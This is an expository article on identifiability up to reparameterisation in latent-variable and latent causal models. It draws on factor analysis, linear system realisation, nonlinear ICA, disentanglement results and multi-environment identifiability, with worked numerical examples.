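# Identifiability up to reparameterisation in latent causal models

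## Latent variables, causal models and what identifiability means

A latent-variable model explains measured data in terms of hidden quantities that are not measured. Psychologists use such models to trace test scores back to a few underlying abilities, and machine-learning researchers use them to trace the pixels of an image back to the objects in the scene. A latent causal model also includes cause and effect among the hidden quantities. Identifiability concerns how much of such a model one could learn from unlimited data. Usually one could not learn all of it, because a modeller can rewrite the hidden quantities in other coordinates, adjust the rest of the model to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. This kind of rewriting is called a reparameterisation.

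If two models are reparameterisations of each other, neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm can tell them apart. This limit is easy to confuse with the separate claim that the true model can be recovered up to some harmless reparameterisation. Such recovery requires assumptions, which may be false.

### From hidden quantities to an observed distribution

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, build a latent-variable model from a latent distribution, a generator f and noise ε. In the common case the noise is added, so each observation is X = f(Z) + ε, where Z is drawn from the latent distribution. Their definition also allows the noise to enter in other ways. The distribution of X over infinitely many draws is called the observed distribution, and it is the only part of the model that can be compared with data.

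*Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) motivates its model with the example of a photographer who photographs a piece of furniture and then labels the picture. The model's two latent factors are the shape of the object, s, and everything else that varies in the scene, v, such as the background. Both factors affect the image x, but only s affects the label y.

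Suppose that half the objects are desks and half are beds, that nine desks in ten stand in an office, and that nine beds in ten stand in a bedroom. Then 45% of scenes are desks in offices, 45% are beds in bedrooms, and the two odd pairings get 5% each. The generator turns each pairing into a clean image, the camera adds grain, and the photographer writes a label, now and then the wrong one. To find how probable a given image-and-label pair is, take each pairing in turn, multiply its share by the chance that it produces that image and by the chance that its shape gets that label, and add up the results. With continuous latent factors the sum becomes an integral:

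p(x, y) = ∫ p(s, v) p(x | s, v) p(y | s) ds dv

The left side is all that the data can ever pin down. The three ingredients on the right are what the modeller wants.

A much smaller model shows the problem. Let Z have a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and let X = 2Z, with no noise. We can also define a new latent variable Z' = 2Z and a new generator that returns its input unchanged, so that X = Z'. The distribution of Z' is the pushforward of the distribution of Z under doubling, meaning the distribution that results from applying the doubling function to Z. About 68% of the values of Z lie between −1 and 1, so about 68% of the values of Z' lie between −2 and 2. Doubling every other interval in the same way gives a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which is the distribution of X in both models. When X = 3, however, the latent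 value is 1.5 in the first model and 3 in the second, and we cannot tell the models apart from any number of X values.

Doubling works because it is invertible, meaning that halving recovers the original value. Squaring would not work, because it sends both 1.5 and −1.5 to 2.25, and a generator that receives only 2.25 cannot recover the sign of X. Any invertible map works, including a nonlinear one, provided the generator first undoes it.

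### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model (SCM) adds the causal structure that the model so far lacks. It has one equation per variable, which determines the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are exogenous, meaning nothing else in the model causes them.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a room. Let L be the light in the room and B the brightness of the picture, with L = U₁ and B = 2L + U₂. The noise terms U₁ and U₂ are independent, and U₂, which represents the camera's quirks, averages to zero. Each equation assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left. The second can be rearranged algebraically as L = (B − U₂)/2, but that is not a valid causal assignment, because brightening the picture does not change the light in the room.

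An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. If a retoucher sets every picture to a brightness of 5, the equation for B becomes B = 5 and the light in the room does not change. This is a hard intervention because it cuts B off from its causes. If a lamp instead fixes the light at L = 3, brightness changes with it and becomes B = 6 + U₂. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) reserves "hard" for setting a variable to a constant, whereas Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses the term "perfect" and also includes any new mechanism that ignores the old causes, such as a retoucher who picks each brightness by rolling dice. A soft intervention only changes how a variable depends on its causes. A dark filter over the lens might change the equation to B = L + U₂, so that brightness still responds to the light, but half as strongly.

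Counterfactuals concern a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the light L was 1 and the picture's brightness was 2.5. How bright would the same picture have been if L had been 2? *Computational Identifiability* (2026) describes the standard method, which has three steps. Abduction calculates the noise from the observed values, as 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Action sets L to 2. Prediction runs the altered equations with the noise held at 0.5 and gives 4.5. Across all pictures, fixing L at 2 gives an average brightness of 4, so the extra 0.5 is particular to this picture. A counterfactual therefore requires more of the model than an intervention does, and an intervention requires more than passive observation. A theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows that data from a lower level of this hierarchy almost never determine the answers to questions at a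 higher level.

Liu and colleagues use imagined interventions to decide where the arrows go in the photograph model. Breaking the camera sensor spoils the image without changing what the photographer writes, so the image does not cause the label. Distracting the photographer spoils the label but not the image, so the label does not cause the image. A different shape would have changed both. They draw no arrow between desks and offices, because moving a desk into a bedroom does not turn the bedroom into an office or the desk into a bed.

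This is a *latent* causal model because the analyst sees only pixels and labels, not shape or background. In the general problem, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) state it in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, an SCM generates the latent variables and an unknown map turns them into observations. The task, called causal representation learning, is to recover the latent variables, or at least causally meaningful groups of them.

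### What "identifiable" means

Economists were the first to face this problem, because they wanted demand curves but had only market records of price and quantity. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with noticing in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upward because it was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who blends the demand and supply equations. If demand has slope −1 and supply has slope +1, then two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation has slope −1/3. The blend still slopes downward, as a demand curve should, and every recorded price and quantity satisfies it. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, developed a general theory of such cases and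 gave an early formal definition of observational equivalence, in which two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables.

Their definition rests on a deliberate idealisation. Forget samples, and suppose that someone knows the observed distribution exactly, which is what ever larger samples approach and never reach. Now fix a class of models and collect every model in it that reproduces this distribution perfectly. The class is identifiable up to a given equivalence relation if any two of the collected models stand in that relation. (An equivalence relation sorts things into non-overlapping groups, as "same length, whatever the unit" sorts measurements.)

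The definition compares fitted models only with each other. If the process that produced the data belongs to the model class, it is one of the perfect fits, so identifiability makes every other perfect fit equivalent to it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that this is a strong assumption, because it requires the latent variables to be real in some sense and the model class to contain the true distribution. Koopmans and Reiersol had a related worry, that researchers would choose assumptions because they give identifiability. They wanted the assumptions to come from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps from simplicity.

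The word "identifiable" means little unless we state what a class of models is identifiable up to. In the bell curve example, suppose the class contains all models of the form X = aZ, where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a is any nonzero number. If the observed standard deviation is 2, the models that fit perfectly are all the pairs with |a|σ = 2, so the class is identifiable up to rescaling Z. If we fix σ = 1 by convention, only a = 2 and a = −2 remain, so the class is identifiable up to a flip of sign. If we also require a to be positive, the answer is unique, which Xi and Bloem-Reddy call strong identifiability. The data are the same in all three cases, and only the restrictions on the models change. Every class of models is identifiable up to observational equivalence, because observationally equivalent models are by definition those that give the same distribution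 of observed data.

With several latent variables, the choice of relation determines whether the result is useful. Li and colleagues describe a strict version, element-wise recovery, in which each learned variable equals one true variable after its own invertible rescaling, with the order of the variables left open. For the photographs, one coordinate might give the width of the object and another the colour of the wall, in unknown units. Their weaker version, block-wise recovery, allows the shape coordinates to be scrambled among themselves, and likewise the background coordinates, but keeps the two groups separate. Recovery up to an invertible linear map is weaker in one respect, because the map can mix the two groups, although it cannot introduce nonlinear distortion. If it adds half the background to the shape, a classifier that reads the "shape" coordinate will also respond to the background.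 A theorem described as an identifiability result could guarantee any one of these three kinds of recovery.

### Close to perfect is a different matter

These theorems depend on perfect fit more than they might seem to. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models. Each model assigns one vector to the input and one to every possible output, and computes the output probabilities from the inner products between them. A known theorem shows that if two such models give identical probabilities everywhere, and the vectors of one of them vary enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map takes one model's input vectors to the other's.

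Nielsen and colleagues then show that two models with nearly identical distributions need not have linearly related representations. They build a second model from the first by shuffling which output gets which vector and moving the input vectors so that each keeps its angle to the vector of its most probable output. As they lengthen all the output vectors, both models become more certain of the same answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, shrinks towards zero. The input vectors stay fixed, and no linear map relates one model's set to the other's. The team found something similar in trained networks, where some classifiers with about equal accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small labelled images, had substantially different internal representations.

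This does not refute the exact theorem. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions under which closeness does guarantee similar representations, and wider networks were closer by that measure in their synthetic experiments. But a proof about perfect fits does not guarantee the same result for a trained network whose fit is only nearly perfect, so that case needs a separate argument.

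### Parameters, latent values, graphs and answers

Identifiability also depends on what someone hopes to recover. Under Ni's definition, which allows for different targets, a target is identified if it takes a single value across all the models in the class that share the observed distribution. Koopmans and Reiersol had defined an identifiable parameter in nearly the same way. It is more common than one might expect for one target to be identified while another is not.

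The parameters here are the latent distribution and the generator. The weights of a neural network are even more redundant, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function they compute. If there is noise, knowing the parameters exactly is not enough to determine the latent value behind a particular observation. Suppose X = 2Z + ε, where Z and ε are independent standard normal variables, and this model is known exactly. Given an observation of X = 3, Z still has a standard deviation of about 0.45 around a mean of 1.2.

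The causal graph and the answer to a single causal question are also separate targets for identification. Ni gives an example with three variables in a chain, X → Y → W, where each arrow multiplies by a constant and the noise is Gaussian. If the constants are 2 and 3, raising X by one unit raises W by six on average. But the same observed distribution also fits the reversed chain, X ← Y ← W, and the fork, X ← Y → W, where intervening on X has no effect on W. Observational data alone therefore can't determine which graph is correct or whether the effect is six or zero.

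Now suppose we learn that W always happens before X, which rules out the forward chain. Y causes W in one of the two remaining graphs and W causes Y in the other, and we can't tell from the data which graph is right. But the effect of X on W is zero in both, so this effect is identifiable even though the graph is not.

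## Why a perfect fit leaves the latent variables undetermined

Doubling a single normally distributed variable gave a second model that no amount of data could distinguish from the first. The same construction works for any number of latent variables, any latent distribution and any generator, and the proof is short.

### The substitution

Take a model that draws Z from a latent distribution P and computes X = f(Z) + ε. Choose any map Φ that sends latent values to latent values and has an inverse Φ⁻¹. It may stretch, rotate or bend the latent space. Now build a second model:

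1. The new latent variable is Z' = Φ(Z), so its distribution is the pushforward of P under Φ.
2. The new generator is f∘Φ⁻¹, which means "undo Φ, then apply f".
3. The noise stays as it was.

Feeding Z' into the new generator gives

f(Φ⁻¹(Z')) = f(Φ⁻¹(Φ(Z))) = f(Z)

The two models therefore agree on every draw before noise is added. Adding the same noise to both gives the same X on every draw, so X has the same distribution under both models. Someone using the second model would draw Z' directly from the pushforward, without computing Z, but this doesn't change the distribution of X, which depends on Z' only through its distribution.

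For a continuous latent variable with density p, the pushforward density at z' is p(Φ⁻¹(z')) times the absolute value of the determinant of Φ⁻¹'s matrix of derivatives, which measures how much Φ⁻¹ expands or shrinks volume at that point. For doubling, this factor is 1/2, so the bell curve becomes twice as wide and half as tall. If the model also produces a label from Z, the second model applies Φ⁻¹ before computing the label's probabilities, so the distribution of labels stays the same too.

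In the photographs of desks and beds, a change of coordinates can make dependent latent factors independent. Suppose we keep the shape as a latent factor but replace the background with a factor that records whether the object is in its usual room. This change is invertible, since "desk, usual room" means an office and "bed, usual room" means a bedroom. In the original coordinates the factors are strongly dependent, because nine desks in ten are in an office but only one bed in ten is. In the new coordinates they are independent, because nine objects in ten are in their usual room whatever their shape. Both descriptions give the same images and labels with the same frequencies. So unless something restricts the choice of coordinates, we cannot even tell from the data whether the latent factors depend on each other.

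### A ceiling, not a guarantee

The proof assumes that Φ is invertible and that the model class allows the new latent distribution and the new generator. If the class contains only linear generators, a nonlinear Φ generally turns a linear f into a nonlinear f∘Φ⁻¹, which the class excludes. Without new data, a modeller can reduce the ambiguity only by restricting the generator or the latent distribution, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove exactly which maps remain possible under a given set of restrictions.

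Two perfect fits are not always related by a change of coordinates. Let Z be standard normal and X = Z². A second model uses |Z| as its latent variable and squares that, so the observed distributions match. But the only map from Z to |Z| consistent with both generators sends 1.5 and −1.5 to the same value, and so has no inverse. The same problem can arise with noise. If X is the sum of a normal signal and normal noise and has variance 2, the signal and the noise may have variance 1 each, or 1.5 and 0.5, and relabelling the latent values does not turn one split into the other.

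Xi and Bloem-Reddy rule out both cases by assumption. They fix the noise and require that matching observed distributions imply matching distributions of f(Z). They also require that no generator sends two latent values to the same output, and that all generators in the class have the same set of possible outputs. Under these assumptions, the map between two models takes each latent value in the first to the latent value in the second that gives the same output. For X = 2Z and X = Z', it takes Z = 1.5 to Z' = 3, because both give X = 3. The two observed distributions are equal exactly when this map carries the first latent distribution to the second. It is also the only map that can connect the two models, apart from differences on a set of latent values with probability zero.

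So the substitution argument sets only a minimum on the ambiguity, and it gives no reason to think that a trained model reaches that minimum. Where the converse holds, recovery up to an arbitrary Φ is still a weak result, because the learned coordinates carry the same information as the true ones but may mix them thoroughly.

### Rotating Gaussian factors

Factor analysis, which psychologists apply to test scores, ran into this problem long before machine learning did. Consider two test scores, measured from their averages, and two independent standard normal factors. In the first model each factor affects one score:

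X₁ = 2Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂

The coefficients 2 and 1 are called loadings. The scores have variances 4 and 1, and their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is zero. In the second model, with independent standard normal factors W₁ and W₂, each factor affects both scores:

X₁ = √2 W₁ − √2 W₂ and X₂ = W₁/√2 + W₂/√2

The variance of X₁ is 2 + 2 = 4 and that of X₂ is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. Variances and covariances fully determine a normal distribution centred on zero, so the two models give the same distribution of scores.

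The second model rotates the factors of the first by 45 degrees: W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2. Suppose a student scores 2 on the first test and 1 on the second. In the first model, both factors are one standard deviation above average. In the second, W₁ is about 1.41 standard deviations above average and W₂ is exactly average. A counsellor could describe this student as moderately good at two things or as very good at one, and could not decide between these descriptions by collecting more test scores, from any number of students.

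Fixing the latent distribution in advance ruled out doubling, but it still allows rotation. The density of two independent standard normals depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotation leaves it unchanged, and any other angle works as well as 45 degrees. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also gives a rough count that makes this unsurprising. Two scores give three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the model has four loadings, so one number, the angle, remains free. With ten scores and ten factors, there are 55 variances and covariances for 100 loadings.

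Rotation matters when the individual factors are supposed to mean something, but not when the goal is only to compress many scores into a few dimensions, because the rotated factors span the same space. With linear mixing, non-Gaussian factors remove the problem, which is the basis of linear independent component analysis. But Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many deep generative models use Gaussian latent variables, which adds the rotation problem to the nonlinear ambiguities.

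### Choosing the inputs does not reveal the state

Test scores are passive observations, but an engineer can often choose a system's input and then record its output. The state lies between the two. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes it as the least information about the past that is enough to predict the past's effect on the future. By this definition, nobody can measure the state directly.

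A linear model in discrete time has a state x, an input u and an output y:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) and y(k) = C x(k)

In a simple model of an oven, x is the stored heat, u is the power supplied and y is the reading on a gauge. With A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 2, half the heat remains after each step, a unit of power adds a unit of heat, and the gauge shows twice the stored heat. If the oven starts cold and receives a single unit pulse of power, the stored heat over the next three steps is 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the gauge reads 2, 1 and 0.5.

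Now record the heat in units half as large, so that the new state is Tx with T = 2. The three coefficients become TAT⁻¹ = 0.5, TB = 2 and CT⁻¹ = 1. The same pulse produces states of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the gauge again reads 2, 1 and 0.5. With several state variables, T is an invertible matrix and can mix them, for example by combining the heat in the walls with the heat in the air. The response k steps after a pulse is still the same, because the Ts cancel:

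(CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ⁻¹(TB) = CAᵏ⁻¹B

Any other input is a series of pulses of various sizes, and a linear system's output is the sum of its responses to those pulses. The two models therefore respond identically to every input.

Kalman then asked which of the possible models is the actual system. Some differ by more than a change of coordinates. If the oven had a second chamber that the power also heated but the gauge did not sense, the readings would be the same, but the state would have two dimensions instead of one, so no invertible matrix could convert one model into the other. The heat in that chamber could even grow by a tenth at every step without changing the readings. To exclude such unnecessary state variables, Kalman considered only irreducible models, now usually called minimal realisations, which use the smallest possible number of state variables. A model is minimal exactly when the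 inputs can steer every part of the state and the outputs reveal every part. For systems whose response does not change over time, he proved that all minimal realisations with constant coefficients agree up to an invertible matrix T. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, adds that there is only one such T for any given pair.

*Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives a proof that constructs T. It arranges the pulse responses in a table and writes the table as a product of two matrices, one describing how the state affects later outputs and the other how earlier inputs affect the state. Both models produce the same table, and because both are minimal, we can solve for the T that connects them. For the oven, the table has a single entry, 2, which factors as 2 × 1 in the first model and 1 × 2 in the second. Comparing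 the input factors gives T = 2.

The response identifies the rate at which the oven loses heat, which is 0.5 in any units, but not the amount of heat. In general, any constant T leaves the eigenvalues of A, which govern growth and decay, unchanged. But Kalman found that this no longer holds if coefficients may vary over time. If we multiply the oven's state by 4ᵏ at step k, the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 at steps 1, 2 and 3 becomes 4, 8, 16. An output coefficient of 2/4ᵏ turns these back into readings of 2, 1 and 0.5. The state dies away in one description and grows without limit in the other, though both give the same readings. Kalman concluded that for such systems it may be impossible to tell from the response whether the system is stable.

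*Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* (Sussmann, 1976) extended the result to a large class of nonlinear systems, those whose equations are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. These systems also have minimal realisations, which are unique up to isomorphism, an invertible change of state coordinates that preserves the dynamics. Unlike in the linear case, this change may bend the state space as well as stretch and rotate it.

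### Independence is not enough

If the latent variables are independent causes of the data, looking for independent coordinates recovers them when the mixing is linear and the variables are non-Gaussian. A construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s shows why this fails when the mixing is nonlinear.

The heights and weights of a large population can be converted into two independent coordinates. The first is a person's height percentile. The second is their relative weight, meaning their weight percentile among people of the same height. In every height group, a tenth of the people fall in the lowest tenth by weight, a tenth in the next, and so on, so knowing someone's height doesn't help predict their relative weight. The conversion is invertible as long as weight varies continuously at each height, because height and relative weight together determine actual weight. A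 model with height and relative weight as its independent sources therefore fits the data perfectly.

The same procedure can start with weight. Suppose both measurements are normal with a correlation of 0.6, and someone is one standard deviation above average in each. Starting with height puts this person at the 84th percentile for height and the 69th for weight among people of that height. Starting with weight puts them at the 84th percentile for weight and the 69th for height among people of that weight. In both cases, the two coordinates are independent across the population and together reproduce the data exactly. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that, in general, reordering the observed variables gives a different solution.

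Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the first coordinate can be any function of the two measurements. For example, it could be body mass index, with the second coordinate being a person's height percentile among people with the same index. Knowing the exact distributions of the true sources would not help identify them, because one can transform each percentile to follow any distribution. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the procedure for more variables, where each new coordinate is a percentile among cases that match on all the previous coordinates.

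Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction and proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second source of false solutions, maps that rearrange the latent values but leave their joint distribution unchanged. One example is the rotation of Gaussian factors. A nonlinear example rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, say 45 degrees at distance 1 and 90 degrees at distance 2. Two independent standard normals remain independent standard normals after this twist, because it only rotates each circle around the centre.

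### The impossibility theorem and the 12,000 models

In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers pursued much the same goal, which they called disentanglement. They wanted networks trained on unlabelled images to learn one coordinate for each factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible in general and measured how the leading methods did in practice.

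Their theorem starts from two or more independent latent variables with a density. It provides infinitely many invertible maps that preserve the joint distribution and mix the variables completely, so that changing any one old coordinate changes every new one. The proof builds these maps in four steps:

1. Convert each latent variable to its percentile.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
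3. Apply a rotation, or a similar distance-preserving map, that mixes every coordinate into every other.
4. Convert back to percentiles and then to the original distributions.

For example, two latent variables spread evenly over the unit square might have the values 0.84 and 0.5. These correspond to standard normal values of about 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76. If only the second latent variable then rises from 0.5 to 0.84, the new coordinates become 0.5 and 0.92, so both change. The conversion to normal values is needed because a 45-degree rotation preserves the joint normal distribution but not the even spread over a square.

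An algorithm that receives only images cannot tell the original latent variables from the mixed ones. A representation that matches the first set perfectly is therefore entangled with respect to the second. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this. The theorem covers only independent latent variables. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats this limit and states the expectation that a similar result holds for dependent ones.

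Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to compare six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Each variant added a different pressure towards a simple or independent code. The team trained each variant on seven image collections whose true factors were known, using six strengths of that pressure and 50 random seeds for each strength. They then scored the codes with six measures of disentanglement.

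The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Quantities computable without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings chosen using labels did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when reused on the same images with the same measure, but in only 54.9% when both changed.

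The seed would be expected to influence the results if many different codes fit equally well, but its influence does not prove that they do. Training can also stop at a poor solution, and a low disentanglement score cannot be used to tell which of the two happened. The team had also fixed the six strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with others. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and both Locatello and colleagues and the *Commentary* acknowledge that real images may have structure that leads a particular method to the right coordinates. The theorem rules out finding those coordinates without inductive biases, which are preferences built into the method that happen to suit the data.

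Some remedies were older than the theorem. The Darmois construction treats each observation as a separate draw from one fixed distribution, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how researchers avoided it by dropping that assumption. They say a 2014 paper by Henning Sprekeler and co-workers probably gave the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing, using time series in which each source had its own pattern of correlation over time. Later proofs used sources whose distributions change between known segments of the data, or with some other observed variable, such as a person's country. The height-and-weight example suggests why this helps. A weight percentile calculated from the whole world's population is independent of height worldwide, but probably not within each country, so requiring independence in every country would show that it is a false source.

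After 2018 the field moved further in this direction. By 2026 Li and colleagues had sorted the constraints in use into four families: sparse causal links, latent distributions that depend on side information, comparisons between related views or interventions, and restrictions on the generator. Even with these constraints, the latent variables can often be recovered only partially. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the simplest models that rely on changing variances recover only the square of each source, so its sign is lost.

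## How assumptions narrow the set of equivalent models

Rotating the factors in factor analysis keeps the generator linear and leaves the factors independent and standard normal. A reparameterisation must do both to give an equivalent model. Doubling a factor keeps the generator linear, but the factor's standard deviation is no longer 1. Rotating each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on its radius preserves the factors' distribution, but the generator would have to become nonlinear to compensate. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that two conditions of this kind determine which reparameterisations give equivalent models in every case their assumptions cover.

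### The intersection theorem

A modeller chooses a class of generators F and a class of latent distributions P, and may pair any generator with any distribution. Each class has its own set of maps from latent values to latent values:

- A(F) contains every map of the form f_b⁻¹∘f_a, where f_a and f_b are generators in F. Such a map applies the first generator and then undoes the second.
- A(P) contains every invertible map that carries some distribution in P to a distribution in P, which may be the same one.

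The theorem states that the indeterminacy set is the intersection A(F) ∩ A(P).

The proof uses the earlier result that two models have the same observed distribution exactly when f_b⁻¹∘f_a carries the first latent distribution to the second. If a map connects two observationally equivalent models, it has the form f_b⁻¹∘f_a, so it belongs to A(F), and it carries one latent distribution in P to another, so it belongs to A(P). Conversely, a map in both sets equals f_b⁻¹∘f_a for some pair of generators and carries some distribution P_a to some P_b. Pairing f_a with P_a and f_b with P_b then gives two models with the same observed distribution.

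The formula also shows why the assumptions are needed. The inverse f_b⁻¹ exists only if f_b is injective, meaning that it never maps two latent values to the same output. The inverse is defined on every output of f_a only if the two generators have the same set of outputs (a common image).

For the model X = aZ, with a nonzero and Z standard normal, f_b⁻¹∘f_a is multiplication by a/b, so A(F) is the set of all multiplications by a nonzero number. A(P) is much larger. It includes, for example, the map that swaps the lower and upper halves of the bell curve, sending the 30th percentile to the 80th and the 80th to the 30th. That map is not a multiplication, and the only multiplications that preserve the standard normal distribution are those by 1 and −1. The intersection of A(F) and A(P) therefore contains only the identity and the flip of sign, as before.

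Xi and Bloem-Reddy call their theory descriptive rather than constructive. Researchers still have to work out the two sets for each new kind of model, which is often difficult.

### Linear mixing with and without Gaussian factors

In factor analysis with as many scores as factors, F contains all invertible matrices, and so does A(F). P contains a single distribution, that of independent standard normals. The only matrices that preserve it are rotations and reflections.

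Linear independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the same generators but lets P contain every distribution with independent, non-Gaussian components. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the only ambiguities left are the order and scale of the sources. His proof uses Darmois's theorem that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one of the new coordinates. Since the map is invertible, each new coordinate is a single old source multiplied by a constant.

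To see why rotation fails, let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2. When W₁ takes its largest value, √2, both sources equal 1 and W₂ must be 0, but when W₁ is 0, W₂ can be anything from −√2 to √2. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, so the class excludes them. Comon's original result even allows one Gaussian source, because a rotation that mixes sources can keep them independent only if at least two are Gaussian.

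Factor analysis determines the scale of the latent variables, but ICA does not. Xi and Bloem-Reddy trace the difference to the latent distributions. Factor analysis fixes the latent distribution in advance, so a map between equivalent models has to preserve it. ICA learns the distribution from the data, so a map only has to produce another distribution in the allowed class. Rescaling is permitted because independent non-Gaussian sources remain independent and non-Gaussian when rescaled.

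These arguments assume the noise is known. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that the sources remain identifiable up to order, scale and shift even if the data contain Gaussian noise of unknown size and correlation. The mixing matrix must have full column rank, so that no source's effect on the data is a linear combination of the others' effects. The sources must also be "Gaussian-free", which is stricter than non-Gaussian. A uniformly distributed source qualifies, but a coin flip plus Gaussian jitter does not, because the jitter could be part of the measurement noise.

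A causal order can remove the remaining ambiguities, as Forré shows for the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM). Suppose the photographer's equations are L = U₁ for light and B = 2L + U₂ for brightness, both variables are measured, and U₁ and U₂ are independent and non-Gaussian. Substituting the first equation into the second gives B = 2U₁ + U₂. ICA recovers the two noise terms in an unknown order and in unknown units, but it also recovers which variables each term affects. Here one term affects both variables and the other affects only brightness. If brightness caused light, the other term would affect only light, so the direction of the arrow is identifiable. The equation for light gives U₁ a coefficient of 1, which fixes its units and makes the effect of light on brightness equal to 2.

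### Data from several environments

With nonlinear mixing, independence rules out far fewer models, as the height-and-weight construction showed. Data from several sources can partly make up for this. Suppose three schools give the same ten tests, and scores depend linearly on two abilities, verbal and mathematical. Within each school, the abilities are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The average (verbal, mathematical) abilities are (0, 0) in an ordinary school, (1, 0) in a language school and (0, 1) in a science school. For now, suppose the modeller takes these averages as given.

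With data from the ordinary school alone, any rotation or reflection of the two abilities fits. Once the language school is added, the map must also leave the point (1, 0) fixed. Only the identity and the reflection that reverses the sign of mathematical ability do this. That reflection would move the science school's average from (0, 1) to (0, −1), so the third school rules it out. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show in a general version of this example that three environments are enough but two are not.

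The reason is that f_b⁻¹∘f_a depends on the generators and not on the school. One map has to connect the two models in every environment at once, so the indeterminacy set becomes

A(F) ∩ A(P¹) ∩ A(P²) ∩ A(P³)

with one term for each environment. A new environment can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. If its latent distribution is the same as an old one's, it changes nothing. The argument requires the generator to be the same everywhere and the modeller to know which observation came from which environment.

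The result still holds if the tests depend on the abilities in an arbitrary nonlinear way, as long as the generator is invertible. At abilities (z₁, z₂), the density of students in the language school divided by the density in the ordinary school is exp(z₁ − ½). For instance, a verbal ability of 1.5 is about 2.7 times as common in the language school. A change of coordinates stretches or squeezes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A map that preserves both distributions must therefore preserve the ratio, and so must preserve z₁. Comparing the science school with the ordinary one fixes z₂ in the same way. Without the science school, the data would still determine z₁ exactly, but flipping the sign of mathematical ability for every student with above-average verbal ability would give the same data.

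Differences between environments can also reveal causal direction. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats the order of observations within an environment as irrelevant and lets the distributions vary between environments. Suppose a photographer uses the same camera in several rooms, some brighter than others. The distribution of photo brightness for a given amount of light is the same in every room, while the distribution of light for a given photo brightness generally changes. Earlier work assumed that both the cause and the mechanism linking it to its effect vary. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for two variables, variation in either one is enough to identify the causal direction.

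### Learning the latent distributions as well

In practice, a modeller rarely knows the average abilities in each school beforehand. The identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, which Khemakhem and co-workers introduced in 2020, learns the latent distributions together with the generator. It requires an observed auxiliary variable u, such as the school or the time of a measurement, and assumes that the latent density has the form

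p(z | u) = m(z) exp(η(u)·T(z) − a(η(u)))

Here the sufficient statistics T(z) are a list of K functions of the latent values, and η(u) is a list of K weights that depend on u. The factor m(z) does not depend on u, and a(η(u)) makes the total probability equal to 1.

Suppose K + 1 values of u change the weights in K independent directions. If two fits a and b are both perfect, and z_a and z_b are the latent values they give for the same observation, then

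T_a(z_a) = L T_b(z_b) + c

for some invertible matrix L and constant c. The proof again compares densities between environments. Taking the logarithm of each ratio removes m(z) and leaves an equation that is linear in T, and K independent equations suffice to solve for it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this part of the result needs neither independent latent variables nor a smooth generator.

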